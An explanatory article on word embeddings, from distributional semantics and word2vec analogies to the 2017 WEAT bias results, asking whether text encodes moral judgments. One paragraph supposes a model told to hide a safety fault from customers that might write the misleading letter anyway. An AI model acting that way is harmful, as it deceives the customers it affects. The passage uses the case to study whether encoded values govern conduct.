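# Word embeddings as early evidence that text encodes human associations and moral judgments

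## How word meanings became vectors, and why moral content in them matters

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that stands for a word. A computer program calculates the numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, by tracking which words appear near each other. Two vectors can be close together or far apart, so a question about meaning, such as whether *cherry* is more like *strawberry* or *digital*, becomes a question about distance or angle.

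Between 2013 and 2022, researchers found that such vectors, first for single words and later for whole sentences, captured more than dictionary meaning. The vectors reproduced common stereotypes, and in some experiments they also separated actions that people approve of from actions that people condemn, although no one had set out to teach the programs ethics. Large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, also learn from text, on a far larger scale. The older results therefore bear on how much a machine can learn about people's values from their writing alone.

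### Words and their neighbours

Word embeddings rely on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words people use in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. For example, *oculist* and *eye-doctor* both appear near *eye* and *examined*. The linguists Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth formulated the hypothesis in the 1950s. Harris described the difference in meaning between two words as "corresponding roughly to the amount of difference in their environments".

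The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses *ongchoi*, a word few English speakers know, to show how context can reveal a word's meaning. A reader might see the word in sentences about sautéing it with garlic, serving it over rice, and its salty leaves. Having seen *spinach*, *chard* and *collard greens* in similar sentences, the reader will guess correctly that ongchoi, or water spinach, is a leafy green. *Distributional Semantics* (Boleda, 2026) treats the link between meaning and use as causal. It argues that similarity in meaning produces similarity in use, so researchers can infer meaning from use.

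A program can do the same by counting the words that appear near each word in the corpus, within a window of perhaps four words on either side. The table below gives some of Jurafsky and Martin's counts from Wikipedia, with one row for each word under study and one column for each neighbour.

| | pie | data | computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
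| information | 5 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector. The vector for *cherry* is (442, 8, 2), a point in a space with three axes. A vector space is the collection of all such points, and its dimension is the number of axes. A full co-occurrence table has a column for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000 words, and most of its entries are zero.

The obvious way to compare two rows is to multiply them column by column and add up the results, which gives their dot product. For *cherry* and *information* that is 442 × 5 + 8 × 3,982 + 2 × 3,325 = 40,716. For *cherry* and *strawberry* it is only 26,520, so by this measure a cherry is more like information than like a strawberry. The trouble is that *information* is a very common word and all its counts are large. Cosine similarity removes the effect by dividing the dot product by the lengths of the two vectors, where a vector's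 length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

cosine(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| × |w|)

*Cherry* has length 442.1 and *information* has length 5,187.7, so their cosine is 40,716 / (442.1 × 5,187.7), or about 0.018. The cosine of *digital* and *information* is 0.996, and that of *cherry* and *strawberry* is nearly 1. A cosine can range from −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions, to 1, for vectors that point the same way, but counts are never negative, so here it cannot fall below 0. Jurafsky and Martin chose the columns by hand to make the contrast clear, and a full table would give less clear-cut figures.

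### Learned embeddings and directions

Raw counts make long vectors. They also treat *car* and *automobile* as unrelated columns, so a word that often appears near *car* may have a very different vector from a word that often appears near *automobile*. A learned embedding is much shorter, usually 50 to 1,000 numbers. The program starts with random numbers for each word and repeatedly adjusts them until they can be used to predict well which words occur near which others. Word2vec, a software package released in 2013, made this method fast and popular. The individual columns no longer have a readable meaning such as "times seen near *pie*". The short vectors still work better in practice, though Jurafsky and Martin say nobody completely understands why.

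A reader can interpret a direction in such a space, meaning a line along which one property varies. In the small table, subtracting the *cherry* row from the *digital* row gives (−437, 1,675, 1,668), a direction that points away from baking and towards computing. *Information* has a cosine of 0.98 with this direction and *strawberry* has one of −0.18, so both words fall on the expected sides.

A direction built from one pair of words is noisy, because words like *digital* and *cherry* differ in many ways besides the one being measured, so researchers average over several pairs. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) use ten pairs of opposites, such as *good* and *bad* or *great* and *terrible*. They subtract the negative word's vector from the positive word's vector in each pair and take the mean of the ten differences. They can then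 score any other word by how far along this direction it falls.

In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) offer a mathematical explanation of why a property lines up along a direction. They model each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. They derive that any two words that differ only in a given attribute are separated by the same vector. Their model also explains an earlier finding that this pattern survives even when researchers delete every co-occurrence of the paired words from the data. A direction for approval could therefore form in a corpus that seldom mentions good and bad acts together.

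Independence is a strong assumption, though, and doubtful for moral words in particular. Psychologists had found decades earlier that people's ratings of *honest*, *kind* and *beautiful* are correlated.

### Good and bad before neural networks

That finding came from Charles Osgood and his colleagues, who published a method called the semantic differential in 1957. They asked people to rate words on seven-point scales between opposite adjectives, such as sweet and sour, rugged and delicate, or sacred and profane. Then they used factor analysis, a statistical technique that looks for a few underlying quantities behind many correlated ratings. Three factors accounted for most of the variation. The largest was evaluation, which ran from good to bad, followed by potency, from strong to weak, and activity, from active to passive. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski,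 Dai and Boutyline, 2025) reports that later studies found roughly the same three factors in many countries and cultural groups.

Osgood thus placed words as points in a space well before anyone computed such points from a corpus. Later researchers often use valence (how pleasant a word is), arousal and dominance, and *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) maps Osgood's three factors onto these. On questionnaires with scales of this kind, people rated *heartbreak* (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and *courageous* (8.0, 5.5, 7.4).

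The scales most closely tied to the evaluation factor included kind/cruel and honest/dishonest, but also beautiful/ugly. Toothache and theft both fall at the bad end, although only theft is morally wrong. A method that recovers evaluation from text therefore captures something that overlaps with moral judgment but is much broader.

Around 1990, Scott Deerwester and colleagues introduced latent semantic analysis, which derived word vectors from text instead of questionnaires. It starts from a table whose rows are words and whose columns are chunks of text, such as paragraphs or whole documents. Each entry counts how often a word appears in a chunk, with more weight given to words that are unusually frequent there. A matrix technique called singular value decomposition finds the dimensions along which the table varies most, and the method keeps only the top few hundred, typically 300. Similarity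 is again the cosine between rows. Words that never appear in the same document can still end up close together, because the compression merges columns with similar patterns of counts.

Researchers tested vectors like these on 80 multiple-choice synonym questions from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, such as which of *imposed*, *believed*, *requested* and *correlated* is closest in meaning to *levied*. *From Frequency to Meaning* (2010), a survey of the field, cites a 2003 vector method that answered 92.5% correctly, compared with 64.5% for the average human test-taker. By then, text statistics could clearly identify synonyms. This didn't show whether they also captured Osgood's first factor, since *good* and *bad* are opposites that appear in many of the same sentences.

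### Praise and criticism from counting

Turney and Littman tested this in *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (2003). They wanted to distinguish words of praise, such as *honest* and *intrepid*, from words of criticism, such as *disturbing* and *superfluous*. They assumed that a word tends to share the positive or negative orientation of its neighbours. They chose seven positive reference words (*good, nice, excellent, positive, fortunate, correct, superior*) and seven negative ones (*bad, nasty, poor, negative, unfortunate, wrong, inferior*). A word's score was its total association with the positive words minus its total association with the negative words.

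Their main measure of association was pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log₂ [ p(a and b) / ( p(a) × p(b) ) ]

If a word appears near *excellent* four times as often as expected by chance, the PMI is 2. If it appears near *excellent* less often than expected, the PMI is negative. Turney and Littman got the counts by querying AltaVista, a search engine at the time that could find pages with two words within ten words of each other. They also defined a version that used cosines from latent semantic analysis instead of PMI.

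The test set contained 3,596 words that human coders had labeled, 1,614 as positive and 1,982 as negative. Always answering "negative" would have been right 55% of the time. The counting method's accuracy depended heavily on how much text it used.

| Corpus | Approximate size in words | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Short documents from novels, newspapers and other sources | 10 million | 61.3% |
| Canadian web pages | 2 billion | 76.1% |
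| All English pages on AltaVista | 100 billion | 82.8% |

On the largest corpus, accuracy rose to 95.5% when the method classified only the half of the words with the strongest scores. For comparison, 25 people who labelled a sample of 28 words agreed with the reference labels 94% of the time. The formula came fairly close to human agreement with fourteen hand-picked words and no training examples. Its accuracy also kept improving as the amount of text grew, which was probably the paper's most suggestive result for a reader in 2003.

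The result may not show moral knowledge, because Turney and Littman measured praise and criticism in general, and moral praise is only one kind. The coders' list counts *absorbent* as positive, for example, and *abolish* as negative regardless of what is abolished. A method that scores single words also can't account for context. It gives *unpredictable* one score, though the word is a complaint about a car's steering and may be a compliment to a film's plot.

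### What it would mean for text to carry values

There was a reason to expect some of these results, and the stronger ones that followed after 2013, to carry over to large language models. Boleda describes these models as a generalization of distributional semantics, with a bottom layer that works much like a set of word embeddings. Whether anyone could have predicted from such results that models trained on text would "represent human values" depends on what that phrase means. It can refer to three different claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

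The weakest claim is that text contains an association. English speakers link flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, and Jurafsky and Martin report that embeddings show the same link. This is a fact about word use and involves no moral judgment. Even when the subject is moral, an association can be a poor guide to what writers believe. "Lying is wrong" and "lying is not wrong" both put *lying* near *wrong*, so they are hard to tell apart by counting which words appear together.

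A stronger claim is that moral ratings computed from a model's vectors can agree with the ratings people would give. Kozlowski and colleagues come close to showing this. They took the vectors of 301 words from the embedding layers of Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google, and scored the words on 28 directions, such as one from *cruel* to *kind*. The scores correlated with survey ratings from 1,750 people in the United States, with correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 across the scales, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These are ratings of isolated words, and ratings of whole actions would be better evidence of moral judgment.

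The strongest claim is that a model acts on the judgment. Suppose a model that handles a company's letters is told to hide a safety fault from customers. Its vectors may well place concealment toward the "wrong" end of a moral direction. If the model refuses, but would have complied had researchers shifted that rating, the judgment governs its conduct. If it writes the misleading letter anyway, the rating was accurate but made no difference. Training to predict text doesn't rule this out, because the model has to predict the letters of swindlers as well as the opinions of judges, and information about right and wrong helps with both.

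Experiments that alter a model's vectors can test whether the judgments encoded in them affect what the model writes. In two versions of Meta's language model Llama, Kozlowski and Boutyline shifted a word's internal vector along one direction, such as from *ugly* towards *beautiful*, and then asked the model to rate the word on other scales. Those ratings shifted too, and they shifted more when the other scale's direction had a higher cosine with the direction of the original shift, although the effect was much smaller in the larger model. The internal ratings therefore influence what the model writes. However, the experiment measured only ratings of words, and a model can rate *cruel* and *kind* correctly without being any less likely to help with something cruel.

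## Word2vec and the analogy results of 2013

Turney and Littman chose what their counting method would measure, and it gave each word a single score for praise or criticism. Word2vec gives each word a vector of several hundred numbers, and nobody decides in advance what any of them stands for. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues created it at Google and published two papers in 2013 in which they added and subtracted these vectors to answer questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?". The king example became a standard illustration of what embeddings can do, although researchers later found that the usual scoring rules overstate how well the arithmetic works.

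### The training task

Skip-gram, one of two training methods in word2vec, turns a corpus into a long series of small prediction problems. The program moves through the text one word at a time and adjusts the vectors so that the central word predicts its neighbours a little better. In "she baked a cherry pie with cream", with a window of two words on each side, the program pairs *cherry* with *baked*, *a*, *pie* and *with*. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) allowed windows of up to ten words on each side. They picked the width at random for each central word, so close neighbours entered the training more often than distant ones.

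Each word has two vectors, one for its appearances at the centre and one for its appearances as a neighbour. Call the central word's vector w and the neighbour's vector c. A large dot product w · c means that the model expects to find the two words together. The original version of skip-gram converts dot products to probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

p(c given w) = e^(w · c) / (the sum of e^(w · c′) over every word c′ in the vocabulary)

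Training aims to maximize the average logarithm of this probability over all the pairs in the corpus. The sum makes this difficult because it has a term for every word in the vocabulary, often 100,000 to 10 million terms, and the program would have to recompute it for every pair.

Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, replaced the softmax with a cheaper task called negative sampling. The program no longer has to find the right neighbour among all possible words. It only has to tell a real pair from a fake one. For every real pair it draws k random "noise" words, with vectors n₁ to nₖ, and tries to maximise

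log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The total is highest when the central word has a large dot product with its real neighbour and strongly negative ones with the noise words. Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 noise words for small corpora and 2 to 5 for large ones. They chose common words as noise more often than rare ones, in proportion to each word's frequency raised to the power 3/4, because that worked best in their trials.

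A single update can be done by hand. Suppose *cherry* is at (1, 0) and *pie*, as a neighbour, is at (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the model's estimated probability that the pair is real is 0.5. The correct value is 1, so the error is 0.5. The program multiplies the error by a small step size, say 0.1, to get 0.05, and adds that fraction of each vector to the other. *Cherry* moves to (1, 0.05), *pie* moves to (0.05, 1), and their dot product rises to 0.1.

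For a noise word, the program subtracts instead. If it pairs *cherry* at (1, 0) with the noise word *tariff* at (1, 1), the dot product is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, where the correct value is 0. The program subtracts 0.073 times each vector from the other, which lowers the dot product to about 0.79. *Cherry* and *strawberry* end up with similar vectors because thousands of updates pull both towards the same neighbours, although the program never compares the two words.

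Very common words such as *the* occur near almost every other word and so carry little information. Mikolov and colleagues therefore dropped each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's share of the corpus and t is about 0.00001. A word that makes up 1% of the text loses about 97% of its occurrences. With five noise words per pair, dropping these occurrences cut training time on a billion words of news from 38 minutes to 14, with no loss of accuracy. An optimised version could process more than 100 billion words in a day on one machine.

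### The test and its scores

Researchers had usually judged word vectors by checking whether the nearest neighbours of a few words looked sensible. Mikolov and colleagues wrote a more demanding test, with 19,544 analogy questions in 14 categories. Five categories, with 8,869 questions, covered meaning or facts about the world, using pairs such as *Athens : Greece* or *brother : sister*. The other nine, with 10,675 questions, mostly covered grammar, using pairs such as *walking : walked* or *mouse : mice*. They listed the pairs by hand and combined them two at a time to make questions, so 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions.

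To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", Mikolov and his colleagues calculated king − man + woman and looked for the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. The vectors below are invented and have three numbers each instead of several hundred.

| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| man | (1, 1, 5) |
| woman | (1, 3, 5) |
| king | (6, 1, 4) |
| queen | (6, 4, 2) |
| prince | (5, 1, 6) |

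Subtracting *man* from *king* gives (5, 0, −1), and adding *woman* gives (6, 3, 4). No word has exactly this vector, so the answer is the closest word, *queen*, with a cosine of 0.958 compared with 0.927 for *prince*. Before word2vec, Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig had reported this analogy using vectors from a recurrent neural network, an older and much slower kind of language model.

Only the exact word counted as correct, so a synonym was an error. But the search skipped the three words in the question, which made the test easier. The table gives some of the January paper's results, in percent.

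| Vectors | Numbers per word | Training words | Semantic | Syntactic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collobert and Weston's neural model | 50 | 660 million | 9.3 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
| Mikolov's recurrent network | 640 | 320 million | 8.6 | 36.5 | 24.6 |
| Skip-gram | 300 | 783 million | 50.0 | 55.9 | 53.3 |
| Skip-gram | 1,000 | 6 billion | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.6 |

A random guess from a vocabulary of this size would almost never be right. Some of the gain came from longer vectors and more text, but the training method mattered too. When Mikolov and colleagues trained four methods on the same 320 million words, with 640 numbers per word, skip-gram got 55% of the semantic questions right and the next best method got 24%. These January models used a different shortcut for the softmax from negative sampling, which the second paper introduced. Negative sampling scored 59% to 61% after training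 on a billion words of news.

Training on more text improved accuracy, as it had for Turney and Littman. On a separate set of 3,218 questions about phrases, such as which hockey team is from Toronto, accuracy rose from 66% with 6 billion words to 72% with 33 billion. The errors were often near misses. Given Japan and sushi, one set of vectors matched Germany with bratwurst, the USA with pizza and France with tapas.

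### Why the arithmetic works

Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg of Bar-Ilan University took much of the mystery out of the method. In *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations* (2014), they showed that when all vectors have length 1, the search is the same as looking for the word x with the highest value of

cosine(x, king) − cosine(x, man) + cosine(x, woman)

The answer is a word that resembles *king* and *woman* and doesn't resemble *man*. This form also explains some of the errors, because one large similarity can outweigh the other two. For the question "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method returned Mosul. In one set of vectors, Iraq was more similar to England than Mosul was (0.049 against 0.031), since both are countries. But Mosul was more similar to Baghdad (0.244 against 0.206), and this larger gap outweighed the first. Levy and Goldberg multiplied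 and divided the similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, which gave the small ones more influence and put Iraq first.

They then tried the questions on vectors made without a neural network, which were long rows of co-occurrence statistics from Wikipedia with one column for each neighbouring word and position. With the multiplying method, they answered 68.2% of Mikolov's questions correctly using these vectors and 66.7% using word2vec's. The relations were therefore already in the statistics of the text, and word2vec's training had preserved them in a much smaller space.

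The same year, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out which statistics those are. Take one word and one neighbour, and call their dot product x. Every real occurrence of the pair pushes x up, and every time the neighbour turns up as a noise word it pushes x down. Let #(w, c) be the number of times the pair occurs, #(w) and #(c) the number of pairs that contain each word, and D the number of pairs in the corpus. Summed over the whole corpus, the two forces are

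upward: #(w, c) × σ(−x)

downward: k × #(w) × #(c) / D × σ(x)

The downward force has this size because k noise words accompany each occurrence of w, and a share #(c)/D of them are c. (This assumes that noise words follow plain word frequency, without the 3/4 power.) Training settles where the forces balance. Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = e^x, the balance point is

x = log [ #(w, c) × D / ( #(w) × #(c) ) ] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k

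The first term is pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure of association that Turney and Littman used. Suppose a corpus yields a million pairs, with *cherry* in 1,000 of them and *pie* in 2,000. By chance, the two words would occur together twice. If they occur together 40 times, the ratio is 20 and the PMI, in natural logarithms, is 3.0. With five noise words, log k is 1.6, so training moves the dot product towards 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4.

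Skip-gram in effect approximates a large table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour, and PMI minus log k in each cell. It finds two far smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of neighbour vectors, whose dot products approximate those cells. This is called implicit factorisation, because the program never writes out the large table. The match is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to vary freely. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so their vectors were too short to match every cell. With five noise words, the training objective missed its best possible value by 39% with 100 numbers per word and by 7% with 1,000.

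The logarithm in PMI makes subtraction meaningful because it turns ratios into differences. Suppose *he* is six times as common near *king* as near *queen*, and six times as common near *man* as near *woman*, and that such ratios match for every other neighbour too. Then the *king* row minus the *queen* row equals the *man* row minus the *woman* row in every column, so king − man + woman gives *queen*. Some earlier theorists took the matching ratios for granted, but Korchinski and colleagues derive them from their assumption of independent attributes.

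Their smallest example has two attributes, royalty and gender, and four words. Each attribute has a strength between 0 and 1. If two words share an attribute of strength s, they occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and if they differ on it, 1 − s times as often. Take 0.49 for royalty and 0.25 for gender. *King* and *queen* share only royalty, so they occur together 1.49 × 0.75 = 1.12 times as often as chance. *King* and *woman* share neither attribute, and their figure is 0.51 × 0.75 = 0.38. Korchinski and colleagues fill a four-by-four table with these ratios and use its strongest directions, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as coordinates. The first three give:

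| Word | Common to all words | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2 | −1.4 | −1 |
| woman | 2 | −1.4 | 1 |
| king | 2 | 1.4 | −1 |
| queen | 2 | 1.4 | 1 |

*King* − *man* + *woman* equals (2, 1.4, 1), which is exactly the vector for *queen*. If the vectors had only the first two coordinates, *king* and *queen* would be identical, because royalty is the stronger attribute and fills the available coordinates first.

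The analogy fails when a fourth coordinate is added for the combination of the two attributes, with a value of 0.7 for *man* and *queen* and −0.7 for *woman* and *king*. On this coordinate, *king* − *man* + *woman* equals −2.1 while *queen* is 0.7, so the nearest word is now *king*. The coordinate exists because the attributes' effects multiply. When Korchinski and colleagues use PMI instead of the raw ratios, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, the fourth coordinate disappears, and the analogy holds exactly, however strong the attributes are. They found that the logarithm also gave better analogies than the raw ratios on Wikipedia text.

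Korchinski and colleagues reject an earlier theory that assumed word vectors spread evenly in all directions, because a few directions in real PMI tables are much stronger than the rest. They acknowledge that their own model also simplifies, since a word like *bank* has several meanings and some attributes apply only to words that have certain other attributes. In simulations, the analogies still held with random noise and with 85% of the possible words removed, so their explanation doesn't depend on a perfectly regular vocabulary.

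### When the question's own words can be the answer

The most damaging criticism of the test is that its results depend on excluding the question's own words from the possible answers. In the invented example earlier, *king* has a cosine of 0.967 with the point (6, 3, 4), higher than *queen*'s 0.958, so *queen* wins only because *king* is excluded. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested real vectors without this exclusion. The answer was the third word of the question (here, *king*) 93% of the time and the second word (*woman*) another 5%.

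Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the check with Google's published vectors. When the input words were allowed as answers, accuracy on Mikolov's questions fell from 74% to 21%, and from 75% to 47% with Levy and Goldberg's multiplying method. The typical result was "man is to king as woman is to king".

The rule barring input words is defensible because, as Linzen concedes, a person who understands analogies wouldn't answer "king" either. But he objects that the rule produces some of the success people had credited to the geometry of the vectors. To find out how much, he tried methods that ignore part of the question. The figures below are overall accuracies for vectors with a five-word window, with the input words barred throughout.

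| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full arithmetic: king − man + woman | 0.60 |
| Leave out *man*: king + woman | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbour of *king* alone | 0.24 |

For plurals, simply choosing the noun's nearest neighbour was right 70% of the time, since that word is often the noun's own plural. Even moving in the opposite direction from the correct one was right 45% of the time. Accuracy on common capitals also dropped from 90% to 53% when the questions were reversed, whereas a single consistent step from capitals to countries would work equally well backwards.

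Rogers, Drozd and Li reached a related conclusion in 2017. According to *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), they and Linzen both found that the arithmetic's accuracy depends heavily on how close together the words already are, and falls as the related words become less similar.

The rule matters most when researchers use analogies as evidence about social attitudes. Under the usual settings, the software cannot return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", so a different answer is weak evidence of a stereotype. The same applies to the well-known "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker".

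Nissim and colleagues also describe how easily researchers can find what they expect in a list of candidate answers. In one 2019 paper, the researchers accidentally ran their queries backwards. The vectors had given "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police", but the paper reported the reverse as evidence of prejudice against black people.

Much of the original finding survives these objections. The full arithmetic beat Linzen's simpler methods in all 14 categories, so the step from *man* to *woman* does carry information about the step from *king* to *queen*. In most cases, though, that information is too weak to outweigh the influence of the starting word. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) also attributes the failures to the steps, which aren't similar enough across pairs for the arithmetic to work, though this doesn't mean that the vectors lack regularities.

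Much of the later work on bias and morality uses a less demanding method than completing analogies. It scores a word by how far it lies along a direction, which doesn't require finding one particular word. Mikolov and colleagues also found in 2013 that averaging over ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised their best models' accuracy by about ten percentage points.

### Relations without labels

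The 2013 results are persuasive mainly because the researchers supplied so little information about what words mean. Mikolov and colleagues plotted the vectors of countries and their capitals using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The countries fell on one side and the capitals on the other, although no one had labelled the capitals or programmed in their relation to countries. The model had learned the relation by predicting neighbouring words. A reader in 2013 could reasonably have concluded that models might also learn other distinctions people make when they write, including ones nobody had thought to test.

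The analogy test offered almost no evidence about moral distinctions. It included the evaluative pairs *ethical* and *unethical*, *acceptable* and *unacceptable*, and *bad* and *worse*, but the questions about them concerned only the forms of words. *Ethical* : *unethical* belonged to the same category as *possibly* : *impossibly*, and a program can complete both if it has learned how a negative prefix changes a word's neighbours.

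None of the 19,544 questions tested whether theft is closer to *ethical* or to *unethical*, so a set of vectors could have produced the right answer to every one even if theft and charity scored as equally good. Researchers could already have tested this by scoring the names of actions along a direction from *bad* to *good*, but neither of the 2013 papers included such a test.

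## The 2017 demonstration of human-like biases

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's 2017 paper *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* tested whether word embeddings reflect people's likes, dislikes and stereotypes, using word lists from earlier psychology experiments on people. The embeddings reproduced all eight of the human findings the paper checked, including the links between flowers and pleasant words and between African American names and unpleasant words.

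### Sorting words against the clock

The human findings came from the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers associations from how fast people sort words. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced it. A participant sits at a keyboard, sees one word at a time, and presses a left or a right key. The flower version has five tasks:

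1. Flower names go left and insect names go right.
2. Pleasant words go left and unpleasant words go right.
3. Both kinds of word appear in turn, so flowers and pleasant words share the left key.
4. The flower and insect keys swap, so insect names now go left.
5. Both kinds appear again, and this time insects share the left key with pleasant words.

The result is the difference in speed between the third and fifth tasks. Thirty-two psychology students took the test, with up to 25 words in each category. On average, they responded 167 milliseconds more slowly when insects shared a key with pleasant words. Greenwald and colleagues took logarithms of the times and divided the average difference by its standard deviation across the students. This gave an effect size (d) of 1.35; by convention, psychologists call 0.8 large. The delay depended on the order of the tasks. Averaged over this test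 and a similar one with musical instruments and weapons, it was 223 milliseconds for students who did the easy pairing first and 129 for the rest.

In a later experiment, white students sorted names instead of flowers. They were faster when European American names shared a key with pleasant words, and this included students who described themselves as unprejudiced. Greenwald and colleagues concluded that the test can detect attitudes people disavow. In the first experiment, its results correlated with questionnaire answers at only about 0.19. But the researchers also suggested that this correlation was low because nearly everyone prefers flowers to insects, which left little variation between people to measure.

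### From reaction times to cosines

Caliskan and colleagues downloaded a ready-made set of word vectors instead of training their own, so that nobody could suspect them of tuning the vectors and so that the results would apply to vectors engineers were already using. The set was made with GloVe, an embedding method that Jeffrey Pennington, Richard Socher and Christopher Manning published in 2014. It was trained on a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words) and had a 300-number vector for each of 2.2 million distinct tokens.

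GloVe starts from a table of counts, where word2vec moves through the text one word at a time. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, give its training objective, which is to make this total as small as possible over all pairs of words i and j:

sum of f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · uⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

Here Xᵢⱼ is a weighted count of how often word j appears near word i, wᵢ is the vector for the word, uⱼ is the vector for its neighbour, and bᵢ and cⱼ are adjustments for each word. The factor f gives less influence to rare pairs. With the usual settings, a pair with a count of 10 gets 18% of the weight of a pair with a count of 100 or more. If the adjustments settle near the logarithms of the two words' own counts, as some researchers have conjectured, the dot product approximates pointwise mutual information, up to a constant. GloVe's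 results would then be close to those of skip-gram, although the methods differ.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. It needs two equal sets of target words, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. Each target word w gets an association score:

s(w, A, B) = (mean cosine of w with the words in A) − (mean cosine of w with the words in B)

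This is close to Turney and Littman's formula for praise and criticism, with cosines in place of mutual information. The effect size then compares the two sets of targets:

d = (mean score in X − mean score in Y) / (standard deviation of the scores of all the target words)

The following figures are invented, to show the steps with two flowers and two insects.

| Word | Mean cosine with pleasant words | Mean cosine with unpleasant words | Association score |
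|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| tulip | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| moth | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| wasp | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

The flowers average 0.15 and the insects −0.10, so the gap is 0.25. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.135, and d is 0.25 / 0.135, or 1.86.

A permutation test then estimates how easily chance could produce such a gap. It splits the same four words into two pairs in all six possible ways and recalculates the difference each time, using sums of scores instead of means. The true split gives 0.30 − (−0.20) = 0.50, while putting *rose* and *moth* against *tulip* and *wasp* gives 0.20. The p-value is the share of splits that give a larger difference than the true one, which here is zero. This is weak evidence, because with six splits the true one would give the largest difference by chance one time in six. Two sets of 25 words allow about 126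 trillion splits, so a tiny p-value is much stronger evidence.

*Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) interprets this p-value as a measure of how well the scores separate the two sets. A value of 0 means they separate the sets perfectly in the expected direction, 0.5 means they do not separate them at all, and 1 means they separate them perfectly in the opposite direction.

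### Why the effect size stops at 2

The WEAT's d looks like the d of the human test, but it has a ceiling. When the two target sets are the same size, the mean of all the scores lies exactly halfway between the two group means. The variance of all the scores therefore equals the average variance inside the groups plus the square of half the gap. In the invented example that is 0.0025 + 0.125² = 0.0181, and its square root is the 0.135 used above. Since the variance inside the groups cannot be negative, the standard deviation is never smaller than half the gap, and d is never larger than 2. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, prove the same limit formally. (With the slightly larger standard deviation that statisticians use for samples, the limit is 1.98 for 50 target words and 1.94 for 16.)

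A high d thus means that the two sets hardly overlap, and it can occur even when the associations are weak. Dividing every score in the invented table by 100 would leave d at 1.86. In the human test, the standard deviation describes how much people differ from one another, so d has no such limit. Greenwald and colleagues reported a d of 2.30 among the students who did the easy pairing first. Caliskan and colleagues warned that their numbers were not directly comparable with the human ones, because the "subjects" in their experiments were words.

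### What the vectors reproduced

The table lists the eight findings. In each row, the first set of targets was associated with the first set of attributes, both in people and in the vectors.

| Targets | Attributes | People tested | d in people | Words per target set | d in GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.35 | 25 | 1.50 |
| Instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 32 | 1.66 | 25 | 1.53 |
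| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 26 | 1.17 | 32 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 39,000 | 0.72 | 8 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 28,000 | 0.82 | 8 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 91 | 1.47 | 8 | 1.24 |
| Mental, physical disease | Temporary, permanent | 135 | 1.01 | 6 | 1.38 |
| Young, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 43,000 | 1.42 | 8 | 1.21 |

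All eight results were statistically significant, the weakest being mathematics and arts at p = 0.018. Caliskan and colleagues got similar results from a second set of vectors built from a different corpus. The vectors match people in the direction of each association but not in its strength. Gender and career has the smallest effect in people (0.72) and the largest in the vectors (1.81), and the correlation between the two columns of effect sizes is about −0.14 across the eight rows. An effect size of 1.81 means that the eight male and eight female names separated almost completely, and comparing it with 0.72 does not show that web text is more sexist than the people who write it.

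Four of the eight rows concern valence, which is broader than moral approval. The rows on race and age are still morally important because many people consider the associations themselves wrong.

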